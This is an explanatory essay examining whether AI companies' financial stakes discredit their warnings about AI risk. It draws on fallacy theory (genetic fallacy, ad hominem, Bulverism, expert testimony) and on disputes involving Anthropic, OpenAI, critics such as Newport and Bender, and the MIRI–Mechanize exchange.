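# Do financial incentives discredit warnings about a hyped technology?

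## What is the charge against warnings from people who profit?

A motive objection is the argument that listeners should reject a claim, or believe it less, because the speaker gains when others believe it. People raise such objections against salesmen, expert witnesses and politicians. In recent years they have often raised them against warnings about artificial intelligence, because many of the best-known warnings come from people who build it. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of human extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hundreds of researchers signed it, as did the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, the companies that make the chatbots ChatGPT and Claude.

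The dispute sharpened in June 2026, when Anthropic and OpenAI were both writing about recursive self-improvement, a stage at which AI systems would design and train their successors with little human help. Daily Sabah reported that Anthropic called this plausible but uncertain and spoke openly of a "loss of control", while OpenAI predicted it by March 2028 and treated it as a goal. Each company also floated international coordination to slow the whole industry, though Anthropic did so only on condition that no competitor used the pause to get ahead. The same month, each announced that it had filed preliminary papers for an initial public offering (IPO), a company's first sale of shares to the public. Gary Marcus, an academic and prominent critic of AI hype, said the talk of a slowdown came across to him as "pre-IPO marketing", meant to address a public backlash against AI.

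Marcus's remark was aimed only at the offer to slow down, which he took as reassurance for a hostile public. He did not say there that self-improving AI is a fantasy, or that fear of it sells shares. The timing also proves little by itself, because similar talk came before both a postponed listing and the largest one on record. By the end of June, Marcus (2026), in *The month Generative AI lost its mojo*, had relayed a New York Times report that OpenAI was leaning towards delaying its listing until the next year. Anthropic went ahead and sold its shares at $83, and they closed at $97.17 on 19 November, their first day of trading, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026).

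### Conflict of interest, motivated reasoning and strategic exaggeration

A person has a conflict of interest when their gain could pull against their duty to judge or report accurately, whether or not it does. According to The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei and his six co-founders together held about 10% of the company, worth roughly $150 billion at the offer price. They therefore have a conflict of interest whenever they tell investors or lawmakers what AI may do. Pointing this out doesn't accuse them of wrongdoing or require a guess about their state of mind.

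People who profit from their warnings can be accused of motivated reasoning or strategic exaggeration. Motivated reasoning is reaching a conclusion partly because one wants to, while sincerely believing that one is following the evidence. Strategic exaggeration is saying more than one believes because one profits from doing so.

A critic needs different evidence to show strategic exaggeration than to show motivated reasoning. For strategic exaggeration, the critic has to show that the speaker's private beliefs differ from his public warning. The evidence could be an internal memo that contradicts the press release, a private forecast milder than the public one, or conduct that would make no sense for someone who believed the warning. In motivated reasoning, the memo and the press release agree because the speaker has convinced himself. A critic might detect it by checking whether people with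 a stake and people without one reach different estimates from the same evidence. Proof that an executive is sincere therefore rebuts the charge of strategic exaggeration but not the charge of motivated reasoning.

Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, separates the sincerity of a warning from the incentives behind it. Writing in Undark about the 2023 statement, he said that he knew many of the signatories, counted some as friends, and thought most of them were genuinely concerned. He still held that social and market forces had helped produce the warning. Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who founded the teaching company DeepLearning.AI, describes how this can happen without anyone lying in *The Psychology of AI Doom*, a letter to readers of his newsletter, The Batch. He has seen people begin with mild statements about AI's dangers, receive attention and praise, and grow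 more alarmist. After a few steps, he thinks, the wish to stay consistent with their earlier statements pushes some of them further.

Cal Newport, a computer scientist at Georgetown University, accused Anthropic of strategic exaggeration on television in Amanpour and Company's *Doom Trolling* (2026). Anthropic had described its model Mythos as too dangerous for general release. Newport argued that the model was no revolutionary advance at finding software vulnerabilities and that the company "turned up the rhetoric" to make it seem exceptional. As evidence, he said that about six weeks later Anthropic announced that it had added guardrails and that all was well. The company's conduct is the right kind of evidence, but it isn't enough here, because a quick reversal would also follow if the danger was real and the guardrails worked. The episode shows exaggeration only if Anthropic knew from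 the start that ordinary guardrails would be enough.

Whichever accusation critics of AI warnings have in mind, they may draw any of four conclusions from it: that the danger is unreal, that it is real but exaggerated, that the speaker is untrustworthy, or that the policy the speaker proposes is bad. These conclusions are independent. An untrustworthy person can describe a real danger, and an honest person who describes one can still propose a terrible law. Much of the confusion about the charge arises because people argue for one conclusion and then act as if they had established another.

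### Danger as advertising

The most common charge is that the warning is a sales pitch. It implies that a technology able to destroy the world must be very powerful, and therefore worth a great deal. Ng says that a few entrepreneurs have used this inference to stir up investors' interest. Calo adds that the warnings also work on customers, because a business that hears about world-changing machines worries less about extinction than about being left behind by competitors who buy them. He thinks governments are open to the same pressure, since a country that believes in the danger will not want China to develop the technology first. According to an essay at Religion News Service, which puts the idea in theological terms, scenarios of apocalypse reveal to believers in the hype that AI is powerful and worth investing in.

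Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington and one of the industry's best-known critics, draws the strongest conclusion. *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026), a notice from her university's Tech Policy Lab, quotes her as calling the companies' alarms "part of this pattern of unsubstantiated claims of power". On this view, the warnings are unsupported because they rely on unsupported claims about how powerful the systems are. The idea that warnings serve as advertising explains why a company might talk about danger even if there were none. But the conclusion that there is no danger, or no good evidence of any, depends on a separate premise about what the systems can do. Calo's argument has the same structure. In 2023 he judged the extinction risk low because he saw no obvious path from models that predict the next word to a machine with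 hostile intent. That is a claim about the technology, which someone could check without knowing who has a financial stake in it.

The most specific evidence for this version of the charge is a reported omission from OpenAI's system card for GPT-4. AI companies often publish these cards voluntarily when they release a model, to describe its training, failures and safety problems. According to Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI* (2026), the GPT-4 card recounted an alarming episode without mentioning the prompts and interventions of the humans involved. The writer asks why a company would choose to make its product sound scarier than it is, and suggests that fear is better advertising than any it could buy. If the account is right, readers of the card got an exaggerated picture of what the model had done unaided. That counts against this particular story and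 is a reason to read system cards carefully, but it does not show whether OpenAI left the prompts out on purpose or what later models can do.

Newport calls AI companies' warnings about their own products "doom trolling", and his complaint is mainly moral. In *Dear AI Companies*, he asks the reader to imagine Ford publishing a glossy paper to warn that its pickup trucks may soon burst into flames, but that nothing can be done while less cautious carmakers exist. He argues that if the companies believe their products might lead to widespread harm, they should stop at once and put every resource into stopping the other laboratories too. If they don't believe it, he says, they are frightening millions of people to enrich a few shareholders.

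Either way the companies look bad, which is the purpose of the argument, but that is a conclusion about the companies and not about AI. One half of the dilemma even allows that the warning might be sincere. The dilemma also omits many intermediate positions. A company might put the chance of disaster at a few percent, or believe that if it withdrew, someone more reckless would take its place. Newport regards that second belief as an excuse, since nobody accepts it from makers of other consumer products. He may be right about the ethics, but an executive who believes it is not lying about the danger. Newport's claim that companies can build useful AI products without advancing towards catastrophe rests on his judgement as a computer scientist, not on the dilemma.

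He is also less sure about the commercial motive than his slogan suggests. In the television interview he said the warnings make the technology seem more important, help to recruit engineers in San Francisco who already think this way, and may bring favourable regulation. But he gave most weight to culture, saying that people in Silicon Valley have come to find such talk normal. His chronology also fits poorly with the idea that the warnings are advertising. He said executives had predicted the end of white-collar work for months, then softened that message and turned to self-improving AI around the time OpenAI and Anthropic began talking to bankers about share sales. If alarm in general raised a company's value, it would be odd to soften a warning that had drawn so much coverage at that moment. A defender can reasonably answer that job losses anger voters, while talk of superintelligence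 makes the product look impressive. But the theory then becomes a claim about particular warnings and particular audiences, which needs evidence from investors' behaviour.

Some critics of the AI industry think this line of attack is a mistake. In *Deflating “Hype” Won’t Save Us*, Blix and Glimmer count "declaring AI doomerism advertising" among the standard moves of AI criticism, and call criticism built on such moves dangerously inadequate for understanding what is going on. They worry that people busy deflating claims about AI will overlook what is already being done with it, from automated slop in the service of far-right politics to a crisis in employment.

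### Rules that burden rivals

David Sacks, a technology entrepreneur who served as the Trump administration's top AI adviser, accuses Anthropic of "fear-mongering" and argues that it is pushing for government regulation with the hidden aim of sidelining its competitors. Daily Sabah reports similar arguments from the French AI researcher Yann LeCun. Ng says companies that train large models have pressed governments to place heavy burdens on competitors, including those that release open-weights models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. A small group that gives its model away may be unable to cover the cost of audits and paperwork, which a company with thousands of employees can absorb.

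The charge descends from a respected idea in economics, usually known as "Baptists and bootleggers", which Bruce Yandle published in 1983 while he was executive director of the US Federal Trade Commission. In *Bootleggers and Baptists*, Yandle recalls joining a government council in 1976 to review proposed regulations, ready to teach the regulators some economics. He found that many of them already knew it. He was more surprised that industry representatives did not always oppose costly rules, and were sometimes afraid that he would succeed in getting rid of them. He came to think that firms and workers often want protection from competition, technological change and losses, and that a carefully built regulation can provide it while the public believes that the only goal is the public interest.

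Yandle's example was the law that shut bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists lobbied for it on principle. Bootleggers, who sold liquor illegally, supported it because it closed their legal competitors for a day. Regulators were content too, since the law was easy to administer. He thought such alliances did best when they addressed a large public concern, because the "solution" could then move money from one group to another.

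Yandle's theory explains why rules pass, whether or not the public concern is justified. Drink did harm in towns with Sunday closing, and the bootleggers' profits did not change that harm. *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect*, Yandle's 1999 paper, called the theory "perhaps novel but crude". Applying it to AI also changes it, because Yandle described two groups with different motives who want the same law, while Sacks describes one company that makes a moral argument, like the Baptists, while profiting from the law, like the bootleggers. Sacks therefore has to show something about Anthropic's private aims, which Yandle never had to do for anyone. Showing that a rule would help the company is not enough, because the rule would help it just as much if the company sincerely believed its warning.

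If its facts hold up, this version of the charge supports a conclusion about policy, that a proposed rule would entrench large companies and do the public more harm than good. Critics can establish that by studying the text of the rule and asking who could afford to comply. Sacks adds that Anthropic is concealing its purpose, which is a conclusion about trustworthiness and needs its own evidence. Neither conclusion bears on whether advanced AI is dangerous, and a person can suspect the motives behind the warnings and still favor regulation. Newport lists regulatory capture, the shaping of rules by a regulated industry for its own benefit, among the possible reasons for the warnings. In the same interview, he calls for consistent and transparent regulation of AI models, similar to safety ratings for cars.

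### Distant dangers and present harms

Meredith Whittaker, president of the encrypted messaging app Signal, says that "the real danger is not in the future" but in present job losses, expanded surveillance and growing concentrations of power. Bender makes much the same complaint in remarks quoted by Tech Policy Lab. She describes companies telling the public to look at the machine that might destroy humanity and ignore the damage to the environment and the exploitation of workers. In this version of the charge, the warning helps the speaker by drawing attention away from problems that would cost the speaker more money.

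Calo says that correcting biased or error-prone systems, or making up for the damage they do to labour and the environment, takes staff and money, and shareholders dislike it. A company that pledges to reduce the risk of extinction, by contrast, can get away with vague white papers, workshops and donations to sympathetic laboratories. He accepts that society could in principle deal with both problems, but replies that money and attention are finite and that the signatories themselves had asked for "priority".

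The fullest statement of the charge comes from AlgorithmWatch, a European organisation that investigates automated decision-making. In *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, Kayser-Bril (2026) argues that AI companies draw attention away from harms people can already document by volunteering that their products may one day wipe out civilisation. He considers this radically different from the tobacco industry's approach. In December 1953, cigarette executives met at the Plaza Hotel in New York to discuss the scientific findings against smoking, and chose to ask for more evidence rather than fight the findings directly. "More research is needed" became the standard defence, and other industries copied it. Kayser-Bril notes that experts for Meta and YouTube were still using it in court in March 2026, against claims that the companies had designed addictive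 products. Even the nuclear industry, he says, always played down its catastrophic risks.

To support the argument, Kayser-Bril notes that official papers on AI risk from the US government in 2016 and the European Commission in 2021 did not mention societal collapse. In March 2023 a group that included Elon Musk called for a moratorium on new language models, but none of the executives in the group observed it. By September 2023 Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, was repeating warnings of extinction and praising the voluntary rules that AI companies had drawn up in the United States. Some months later, according to Kayser-Bril, she pushed to weaken much of the EU's AI Act.

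Talk of extinction reached the top of European politics quickly, but the sequence of events doesn't show that it caused the weaker law, which many companies and governments wanted for ordinary commercial reasons. The contrast with tobacco also weakens the argument, because in Kayser-Bril's own examples, companies with dangerous products protect their profits by denying the danger. AI companies that announce a danger are an exception that needs explaining. They might be trying to divert attention, or they might believe the danger is real. Kayser-Bril thinks a secret plan is unlikely and supposes that the executives saw how powerful the story was and pushed ahead.

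All this supports a conclusion about priorities, that governments should give their limited attention to harms that are already happening, so the proposed policy is bad or at least premature. That can be true even if the distant danger is real, provided it is improbable or remote enough. Whittaker's phrase "the real danger" can suggest the stronger claim that the distant danger is unreal. Kayser-Bril goes further in that direction when he says that the executives rely more on *Terminator* and *The Matrix* than on facts, but the existence of discrimination and surveillance today cannot establish that the distant danger is unreal.

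### Alarm as a livelihood

The remaining version of the charge targets people who may own no shares in AI companies. Campaigners raise money by warning of a threat, researchers win grants and invitations by studying it, and politicians get to pose as rescuers. Ng argues that alarm is an easy way to get attention, makes the speaker seem relevant, and can create customers for a business that helps companies comply with new rules. On the last point, he cites a conflict of interest involving a prominent backer of SB-1047, a California AI safety bill.

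Ng concludes that the fears are exaggerated and that the exaggeration does harm, though he says that AI does have problems people should address. He doesn't think his list of incentives reveals much about any particular person, because an individual's motives are hard to guess. When he argues about a policy, he therefore tries to stick to its effects, such as whether it would stifle open-source software. He also discloses that he strongly favours open source and the AI community.

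Lee Vinsel, who studies technology and society at Virginia Tech, had made a related criticism of his own profession before ChatGPT existed. His post "You're Doing It Wrong: Notes on Criticism and Technology Hype", of 1 February 2021, introduced the word "criti-hype" for criticism that builds on promoters' claims. The promoter says that a new technology will transform society, and the critic, without checking whether it can, agrees and adds that the transformation will be terrible. Both tell the public that the technology is enormously powerful, so the critic gives the promoter free publicity. Vice applied the idea to AI in *Big Tech Wants You to Think AI Will Kill Us All* and admitted that its own technology desk was fond of this sort of doom.

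Vinsel returned to the subject in a 2024 essay. According to the summary in NEPC's *Start Where the Pain Is*, he complained that academics who publicly deplore the harms of technology often choose to study the latest "emerging" inventions, which hardly anyone uses yet, and neglect the things that are hurting people now. He was criticising how scholars pick their topics, which doesn't require assuming that they are greedy or insincere.

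Vinsel's argument supports the conclusion that critics exaggerate when they borrow their picture of a technology from its sellers. How far they exaggerate depends on how far the sellers did, and finding that out requires examining the technology. LeCun (2023), then chief AI scientist at Meta, recommended Vinsel's post as an excellent paper and defined criti-hype as work that "magnifies the imagined dangers of a new technology". Vinsel had faulted critics for trusting the industry's claims too much, but LeCun used the idea as a reason to trust the critics less. By calling the dangers "imagined", LeCun also assumed they weren't real, which was the point in dispute.

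## Is it a fallacy to point to the speaker's motive?

A motive objection can be a fallacy or a sensible precaution, depending on the conclusion that someone draws from it. A fallacy, in the working definition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fallacies*, is an argument that seems to be better than it really is. Critics who mention a speaker's shares or salary often stop there and leave the audience to supply the conclusion, which makes their argument hard to assess. Written out, the objection has three premises:

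1. The speaker claims that a technology is dangerous.
2. The speaker gains if other people believe the claim.
3. People who gain from such belief sometimes make a claim whether or not it is true.

A critic might then conclude any of the following:

- The claim is false.
- The speaker's word gives the claim little support.
- The speaker's argument for the claim is bad.

Suppose a roofer tells a homeowner that a beam is rotten and that she needs a new roof, for which he charges $20,000. The premises are as true of him as they are of an AI executive. They would still be true if the beam were sound, because he would earn the same fee. Since the premises hold whether the beam is rotten or sound, it doesn't follow from them that the beam is sound.

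The fee does affect how far to trust him. If he reports rot only when he finds it, his report is good evidence. If he recommends a new roof to everyone, he would have said the same about a sound beam, and the homeowner has learned nothing from him. A critic therefore needs a stronger version of the last premise to reach the conclusion about the speaker's word, namely that this speaker would probably have made the claim even if it were false. The more probable that is, the more his word should be discounted. But even if his word should be ignored entirely, his greed is not evidence that the beam is sound, and the homeowner still has the evidence she had before he called, such as the age of the roof and the stains on the ceiling.

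Now suppose the roofer takes her up the ladder and pushes a screwdriver into the wood up to its handle. He has given her an argument she can check. The screwdriver would go in just as far if he were working for free, so his fee gives her no reason to think the argument is bad.

Most real arguments depend more on testimony than this one does. If the roofer shows her a photograph instead, she has to take his word that it is of her roof. Similarly, when an AI company argues from tests that nobody outside the company has seen, others have to take its word for some of the premises. They can reasonably question those premises because of the company's motive, but the motive doesn't affect the rest of the argument.

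### The genetic fallacy and its relatives

Concluding that a claim is false because the speaker gains from it is an example of the genetic fallacy, the error of judging whether a claim is true by its origin. Reference works often trace the name to a logic textbook that Morris Cohen and Ernest Nagel published in 1934. Mortimer Adler had already complained of "the fallacy of genetic interpretation" in a 1926 book review, describing the general error as substituting psychology for logic. In one stock example, a council ignores all objections to a new bus timetable because only private property developers raised them. The developers have an obvious interest, but they may also know where future passengers will live.

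A circumstantial ad hominem attacks a claim by pointing to the speaker's situation, such as a job or an investment. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of industrialists who produce scientific studies finding that the pollution from their own factories is within the law. Critics may reject the studies as self-serving, even though the studies could be sound.

Krabbe and Walton (1993), in *It's All Very Well for You to Talk!*, prefer to keep "circumstantial" for charges of inconsistency, as when a journalist reminds a politician who favours military force that he used to be a conscientious objector. They call an attack on someone's interests the "bias type" of ad hominem, and point out that the two attacks are almost opposites. One critic objects that the speaker's words don't fit his conduct, and the other that they fit his interests too well. AI companies face both charges.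 Newport accuses them of inconsistency when he demands that they either stop building or stop warning, and Sacks alleges bias when he claims that Anthropic wants regulation to sideline its rivals.

Poisoning the well is a more extreme attack, in which the critic claims that the speaker is so biased or dishonest that nothing he says can ever be trusted. In Krabbe and Walton's example, a journalist tells a politician that as a member of his party he can never assess the matter objectively. They consider this move always fallacious in a discussion meant to resolve a disagreement, because it leaves the politician with no possible reply. Someone who decided never to listen to an AI company about danger would do the same. He would avoid some sales talk, but he would also have to ignore the company's admissions of its own failures, which are often hard to get from anyone else.

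In the 1940s, C. S. Lewis coined the term "Bulverism" for the related habit of assuming that an opponent is wrong and explaining how they came to be wrong, without first refuting them. He named it after the imaginary Ezekiel Bulver, who at age five hears his father say, correctly, that two sides of a triangle are together longer than the third. Bulver's mother answers, "Oh you say that because you are a man," and Bulver concludes that he never needs to refute anyone.

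Lewis objected to psychological explanations of a belief only when people offer them before showing that the belief is wrong. He imagined a man who does his accounts and concludes that he has a large balance at the bank. Anyone who wants to know whether this is wishful thinking has to check the man's arithmetic, because they can't find out by studying his wishes. If the arithmetic is wrong, his wishes may help to explain the mistake. Similarly, Ng's account of how attention and praise push people towards alarm could explain why they exaggerate, once somebody has shown that they do.

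The bank balance example suits Lewis's argument because anyone with the figures can redo the arithmetic. But when a lender has only the man's word for the balance, it matters a good deal whether the man wants a loan.

### Answering a statement and answering an argument

The difference between the lender and the person with the accounts is close to a distinction the philosopher David Hitchcock draws in *Is there an argumentum ad hominem fallacy?* Textbooks commonly accept personal attacks as legitimate in some cases, such as when a critic questions the credibility of something a person has asserted on his own say-so. Hitchcock points out that this critic is answering a statement, not an argument. Since the statement is supported only by the speaker's word, it makes sense to examine the speaker.

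Hitchcock then argues that there is no ad hominem fallacy. He takes a fallacy to be a mistake in reasoning that people actually make fairly often and that tends to deceive. To identify an ad hominem fallacy, a logician has to show that a real speaker used an allegation of bias as proof that a position was false or an argument flawed. Hitchcock thinks textbooks read this inference into remarks that had another purpose.

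One of Hitchcock's examples is an exchange of letters in a Canadian newspaper in 2006. An executive of the Fur Council of Canada attacked the actress Brigitte Bardot, who was campaigning against the seal hunt, by listing her convictions for inciting hatred. A reader replied sarcastically that nobody would accuse the executive of merely protecting his industry's profits. Hitchcock considers the reply legitimate. The reader opposed the hunt on separate grounds, as a bloody massacre, and mentioned profits only to damage the executive's standing, as the executive had tried to damage Bardot's.

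Hitchcock's other example is less convincing. In August 2005 a speaker on climate change told his audience on a slide that almost all criticisms of climate predictions were backed by people with much to lose if policies changed. When someone asked what he wanted the audience to conclude, he answered that the critics were not motivated by a scientific interest in the truth. Hitchcock later suggested by email that such a remark usually serves as a warning to examine the opponent's argument very carefully, and the speaker agreed at once. But he accepted this modest reading only after a logician had offered it. His first answer was an accusation about motives, and some listeners may well have concluded from it that the criticisms were wrong.

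Hitchcock agrees that it would be a mistake to treat an allegation of bias as proof that a position is incorrect, whether or not that mistake belongs in the textbooks. The allegation puts listeners on their guard. They need to be more careful when they have only the speaker's statement, and then they have good reason to ask about the speaker's interests. If they also have the argument, they can look for flaws in it.

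In Krabbe and Walton's example of such a warning, Wilma argues that reports about acid rain are exaggerated and that action would be prohibitively expensive. Bob points out that she is on the board of a coal company. Krabbe and Walton think Bob's point is valuable, particularly if Wilma hadn't mentioned her position. They also think people easily overestimate the weight of such a point and treat it as settling the argument.

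Even if Wilma changed her mind and said acid rain was a serious problem, critics could ask why she was helping to cause it. Krabbe and Walton call this predicament the Houtlosser Dilemma, after Peter Houtlosser, who pointed it out in a 1991 discussion of the example. AI executives are in much the same position. If they play down the danger, critics can compare them to cigarette companies. If they warn of it, critics can ask why they continue to build the technology, or call the warning an advertisement. When critics can object to whatever an executive says, their objections can't help anyone decide which answer is true.

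Krabbe and Walton propose treating the objection as shifting a burden to the speaker, who can then meet it. Wilma might admit that people would expect her view from a coal company's director, but add that an independent agency recently reached the same result. Bob would then have to respond to the agency's finding. An AI company could likewise let outsiders repeat the test behind its warning. Suspicion is reasonable if the company refuses, but if outsiders get the same result, the company's motives no longer matter much in judging it.

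### The genetic heuristic

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about the dangers of advanced AI for more than two decades, reaches a similar position by a different argument in his 2008 essay *The Genetic Fallacy*. He begins by asking what makes a belief reliable, if not its causes. Judging a claim by its origins can be sensible. People who can't work through a chess position themselves trust a move from the computer Deep Blue because they know something about the process that produced it.

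Yudkowsky separates the original cause of a belief from its present justification, which is the sum of all the evidence now known for and against it. The chemist Kekulé first saw the ring structure of benzene in a dream. A dream is a poor source of information about molecules, but experiments have since confirmed the structure so thoroughly that its source is irrelevant. Where no such evidence exists, Yudkowsky advises paying attention to sources, which includes distrusting people with untrustworthy motives if they can't offer arguments independent of their own authority. In a comment on the essay, the computer scientist Hal Finney suggested calling this correct use of origins "the genetic heuristic", since a heuristic is a rule of thumb that helps most when better evidence is missing.

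Yudkowsky also asks people to be suspicious of attacks on the origins of beliefs they already dislike, and to give technical arguments priority where they exist. He thinks someone who loses faith in a source should go back and doubt everything they learned from it, because ideas tend to survive long after the reason for believing them has gone. They should not switch to believing the opposite, since "reversed stupidity is not intelligence". His advice implies that someone who became worried about AI mainly because a chief executive sounded worried should reconsider when they learn about the executive's shares, but should not take the shares as evidence that AI is safe.

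A commenter under the essay thought this was still too generous to interested speakers. He proposed heavily discounting any argument from a group that will make money by persuading people, however good its evidence. His example was an imagined drug company scientist who works hard to establish that a new drug does not cause a particular side effect. The scientist is honest and the result is correct, but because the company wanted to show that the drug was safe, nearly all the thinking went into that one side effect and nobody looked for others.

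The example shows a real weakness in the advice to judge an argument by its steps. An argument can mislead even if every step is sound, because a self-interested person may have chosen which facts to collect. But the example doesn't justify the commenter's rule, because the drug company's study is still good evidence about the side effect it examined. The company's motive gives outsiders a reason to run the missing tests, and the results of those tests decide the matter.

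Knowing these distinctions doesn't guarantee that people will respond sensibly to motive objections. Yap argues in *Ad Hominem Fallacies, Bias, and Testimony* that biases, especially unconscious ones, can make an irrelevant personal attack seem effective even when people recognise that it is irrelevant. If she is right, a critic who mentions an executive's fortune may discredit the executive's warning even after adding that the fortune proves nothing, and teaching people the names of fallacies will only partly protect them.

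### Yudkowsky and Soares's reply

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, his colleague at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argue in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that a race to build AI more capable than humans is likely to kill everyone. On the book's website, their answer to the question *Isn’t this all just fear-mongering by AI leaders to increase status* begins with "No".

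Yudkowsky and Soares mainly argue that executives' schemes have no bearing on how smart machines would behave. The machines will do whatever their design and training lead them to do, whether the executives are trying to hype their products or to look responsible in front of lawmakers and worried researchers. Yudkowsky and Soares write that whether talking about danger is profitable doesn't affect whether the danger is real. They ask readers to examine whether anyone can create an AI that would stay friendly after surpassing human intelligence, and to leave "the people standing nearby" out of it.

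This is a good answer to anyone who infers from the profits that there is no danger. It is weaker against someone who only wants to know how much to trust an executive's warning. Yudkowsky and Soares concede that questions about fundraising can reveal "a little about how much to trust the CEOs". "A little" is probably right for a reader who knows the technical arguments, because the executives' word was never a large part of the case. But someone who worried only because the people building AI seemed frightened of it could lose most of their reason to worry after learning of a financial motive.

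Yudkowsky and Soares offer such a reader other witnesses. They say that researchers with no corporate incentives, themselves included, were warning against a race to smarter-than-human AI years before the present companies existed. They say they told Sam Altman and Elon Musk that the idea of OpenAI seemed foolish before it was founded, and advised Dario Amodei against scaling up AI systems before he joined the company. They also mention a Nobel laureate, the world's most cited living scientist, a steady trickle of whistleblowers, the late Pope, and Lina Khan. Khan put the chance that AI will kill everyone at perhaps 15% in 2023, when she chaired the US Federal Trade Commission.

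This part of the reply is testimony, and it works only if a speaker's incentives affect how far we should trust them. That is consistent with the concession about the CEOs, but it means Yudkowsky and Soares rely on the same principle as their critics. Independence also doesn't make someone competent to judge the risk. The Pope and the head of a trade regulator, both on the list, had no shares to promote, but they also had no special knowledge of how machines would behave. Their worry mostly shows that the experts they listened to had persuaded them.

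In 2015 Altman wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity. According to the reply by Yudkowsky and Soares, he left that threat out when he addressed Congress in 2023 and instead listed concerns such as privacy, disinformation and economic impacts. They cite this as an example of executives being two-faced, and say that the laboratories routinely play the danger down. If so, the simple theory that executives talk about extinction whenever they have an audience is wrong, although someone who distrusts Altman can still say that he chose the message to suit his audience.

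### Listeners who cannot judge the argument

Yudkowsky and Soares advise engaging with the arguments, but that is hard for people without the training to assess them. In *Experts*, the philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001) studied how laypeople can decide which of two or more rival experts is most credible. Because laypeople can't settle the dispute directly, they have to judge the experts by indirect signs.

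Goldman discusses five kinds of evidence that a novice might use. He can listen to the experts argue and notice who answers objections. He can find out whether other experts agree, look at credentials and other professional assessments, and check how each expert's past claims turned out. He can also consider the experts' interests and biases. Who profits is part of the best evidence a novice has, so it would be unfair to accuse him of a fallacy for considering it.

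Knowing rival experts' interests may help a listener decide whom to believe, but it doesn't show whether the other expert is wrong, or where. It is most useful when only one of them has something to gain. Interests are also only one sign among several, so an expert with a financial interest and a long record of correct predictions may deserve more trust than an independent one with a bad record.

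Critics of this approach object that a novice may need expertise to read the signs correctly. It takes some knowledge of a field to tell a real refutation from mere confidence, or an important interest from a trivial one. Mizrahi, in *Arguments from Expert Opinion and Persistent Bias*, also cites evidence that experts are vulnerable to much the same cognitive biases as novices. An expert with no money at stake can still be overconfident or attached to an old theory, so finding one without a financial interest removes only one source of error.

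### The Mechanize dispute

Objections to a speaker's motive are harder to use when both sides of a disagreement have something to gain. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu founded Mechanize, a company whose long-term aim is to enable the automation of all valuable work in the economy. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (2025), published on the company's website, they criticised Yudkowsky and Soares's book. They would lose out if governments took the book's advice.

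Much of the essay by Barnett and colleagues consists of arguments that readers can check. Yudkowsky and Soares compare the training of AI to evolution, which produced human desires that would have been hard to predict. Barnett and colleagues reply that natural selection can shape an animal's behaviour only through its genes, whereas gradient descent, the usual method of training neural networks, adjusts every parameter of the network directly. They expect this finer control to make the results of training much more predictable. They also complain that the book offers parables instead of evidence. Whether these points are correct does not depend on who owns Mechanize. Readers must take some other claims a little more on trust, such as the statement that people rarely, if ever, catch AI systems plotting to kill everyone, but outsiders can investigate that too.

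In January 2026 Vasco Grilo reposted the essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site where many people work on or donate to AI safety. Nick Laing was the first commenter to raise the founders' motives. He called their arguments reasonable, but said they were so "motivated" that he found it hard to read them in good faith. He said he would have been much more open to the same arguments from researchers or philosophers who weren't running such a company. Laing also disputed the essay on its merits, saying the book's evidence was weak but meaningful. But he discounted arguments he had just called reasonable because of the founders' motives, without saying which step he thought their interests had corrupted. Another commenter asked him to name the parts he considered motivated reasoning.

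Yarrow Bouchard replied that Laing's logic "cuts both ways". MIRI pays Yudkowsky and Soares, and Bouchard argued that its donors would probably stop giving if the two announced that the risk of extinction was extremely low. Bouchard also suggested that Yudkowsky and Soares had a stronger interest than Mechanize's founders, who could use their technical skills to work on AI safety instead, while experience at MIRI was of little use elsewhere. Bouchard said these were not serious accusations. They were meant to show how easily people make such charges against opponents and overlook the same charge against their own side.

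### Does symmetry cancel the objection?

If both sides have equal interests, the objection gives no reason to prefer either one. A person who dismisses Mechanize because its founders profit from AI, and then believes MIRI, has to explain why MIRI's salaries don't count. But symmetry doesn't make either side's word more reliable. If the homeowner asks a second contractor, who sells beam repairs and insists that a repair will do, she has two interested opinions and still doesn't know the state of the beam. She should discount both opinions and check the beam herself with a screwdriver.

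Comparing the two sides' interests can restore some of the objection's force when those interests are unequal. Thomas Kwa, a former MIRI intern, argued that they were very unequal here. He thought Yudkowsky's salary, which Bouchard had put at $600,000, was ordinary for an experienced person in the AI industry, whereas Barnett would probably become a billionaire if Mechanize succeeded. Kwa also doubted that Yudkowsky would lose his living if he changed his mind. Donors might keep supporting him if he turned to a subtler problem in AI safety, and he might even gain donors if his views moved closer to the mainstream.

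Some commenters objected that $600,000 is a lot of money. It is, but as another participant, Nick K., pointed out, an income gives someone a motive to hold a belief only to the extent that giving up the belief would mean losing the income. A badly paid person with nowhere else to go may therefore have a stronger reason to deceive himself than a highly paid person who could earn as much on the other side.

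Barnett joined the discussion and accepted much of this comparison. He called the claim that money meaningfully influenced Yudkowsky's views "very weak", and the same claim about himself "more plausible", because he stood to profit far more. But he denied that the claim about himself was true. He said he had been publicly sceptical of arguments about AI risk since at least 2023, and had no plan to start an AI company until shortly before founding Mechanize. He also thought writing essays was a poor way to get rich compared with building the company, and that people's social circles influence their opinions much more than money does.

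Yudkowsky said he had received a one-time gift of cryptocurrency, separate from his MIRI salary, and understood that it was partly meant to leave him freer to change his mind. He also said he had already changed MIRI's public mission sharply twice. In 2001 he told its main financial supporter, who had been paying for a rush towards more capable AI, that work on making AI safe might have to come first. In the early 2020s he declared that technical research would not solve the problem in time, and MIRI mostly turned to warning the public. He concluded that a third change would probably not put him out of a job.

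These histories are relevant because a belief someone held before it paid can't have started with the money, but they don't show that money has no influence now. A person can arrive at a view honestly and then find it hard to give up once he has built a company or a career on it. Nick K. made a similar reply to Barnett, saying that Barnett's defence answered a charge of outright deception. Someone deceiving himself may make considerable sacrifices to keep his story about himself consistent.

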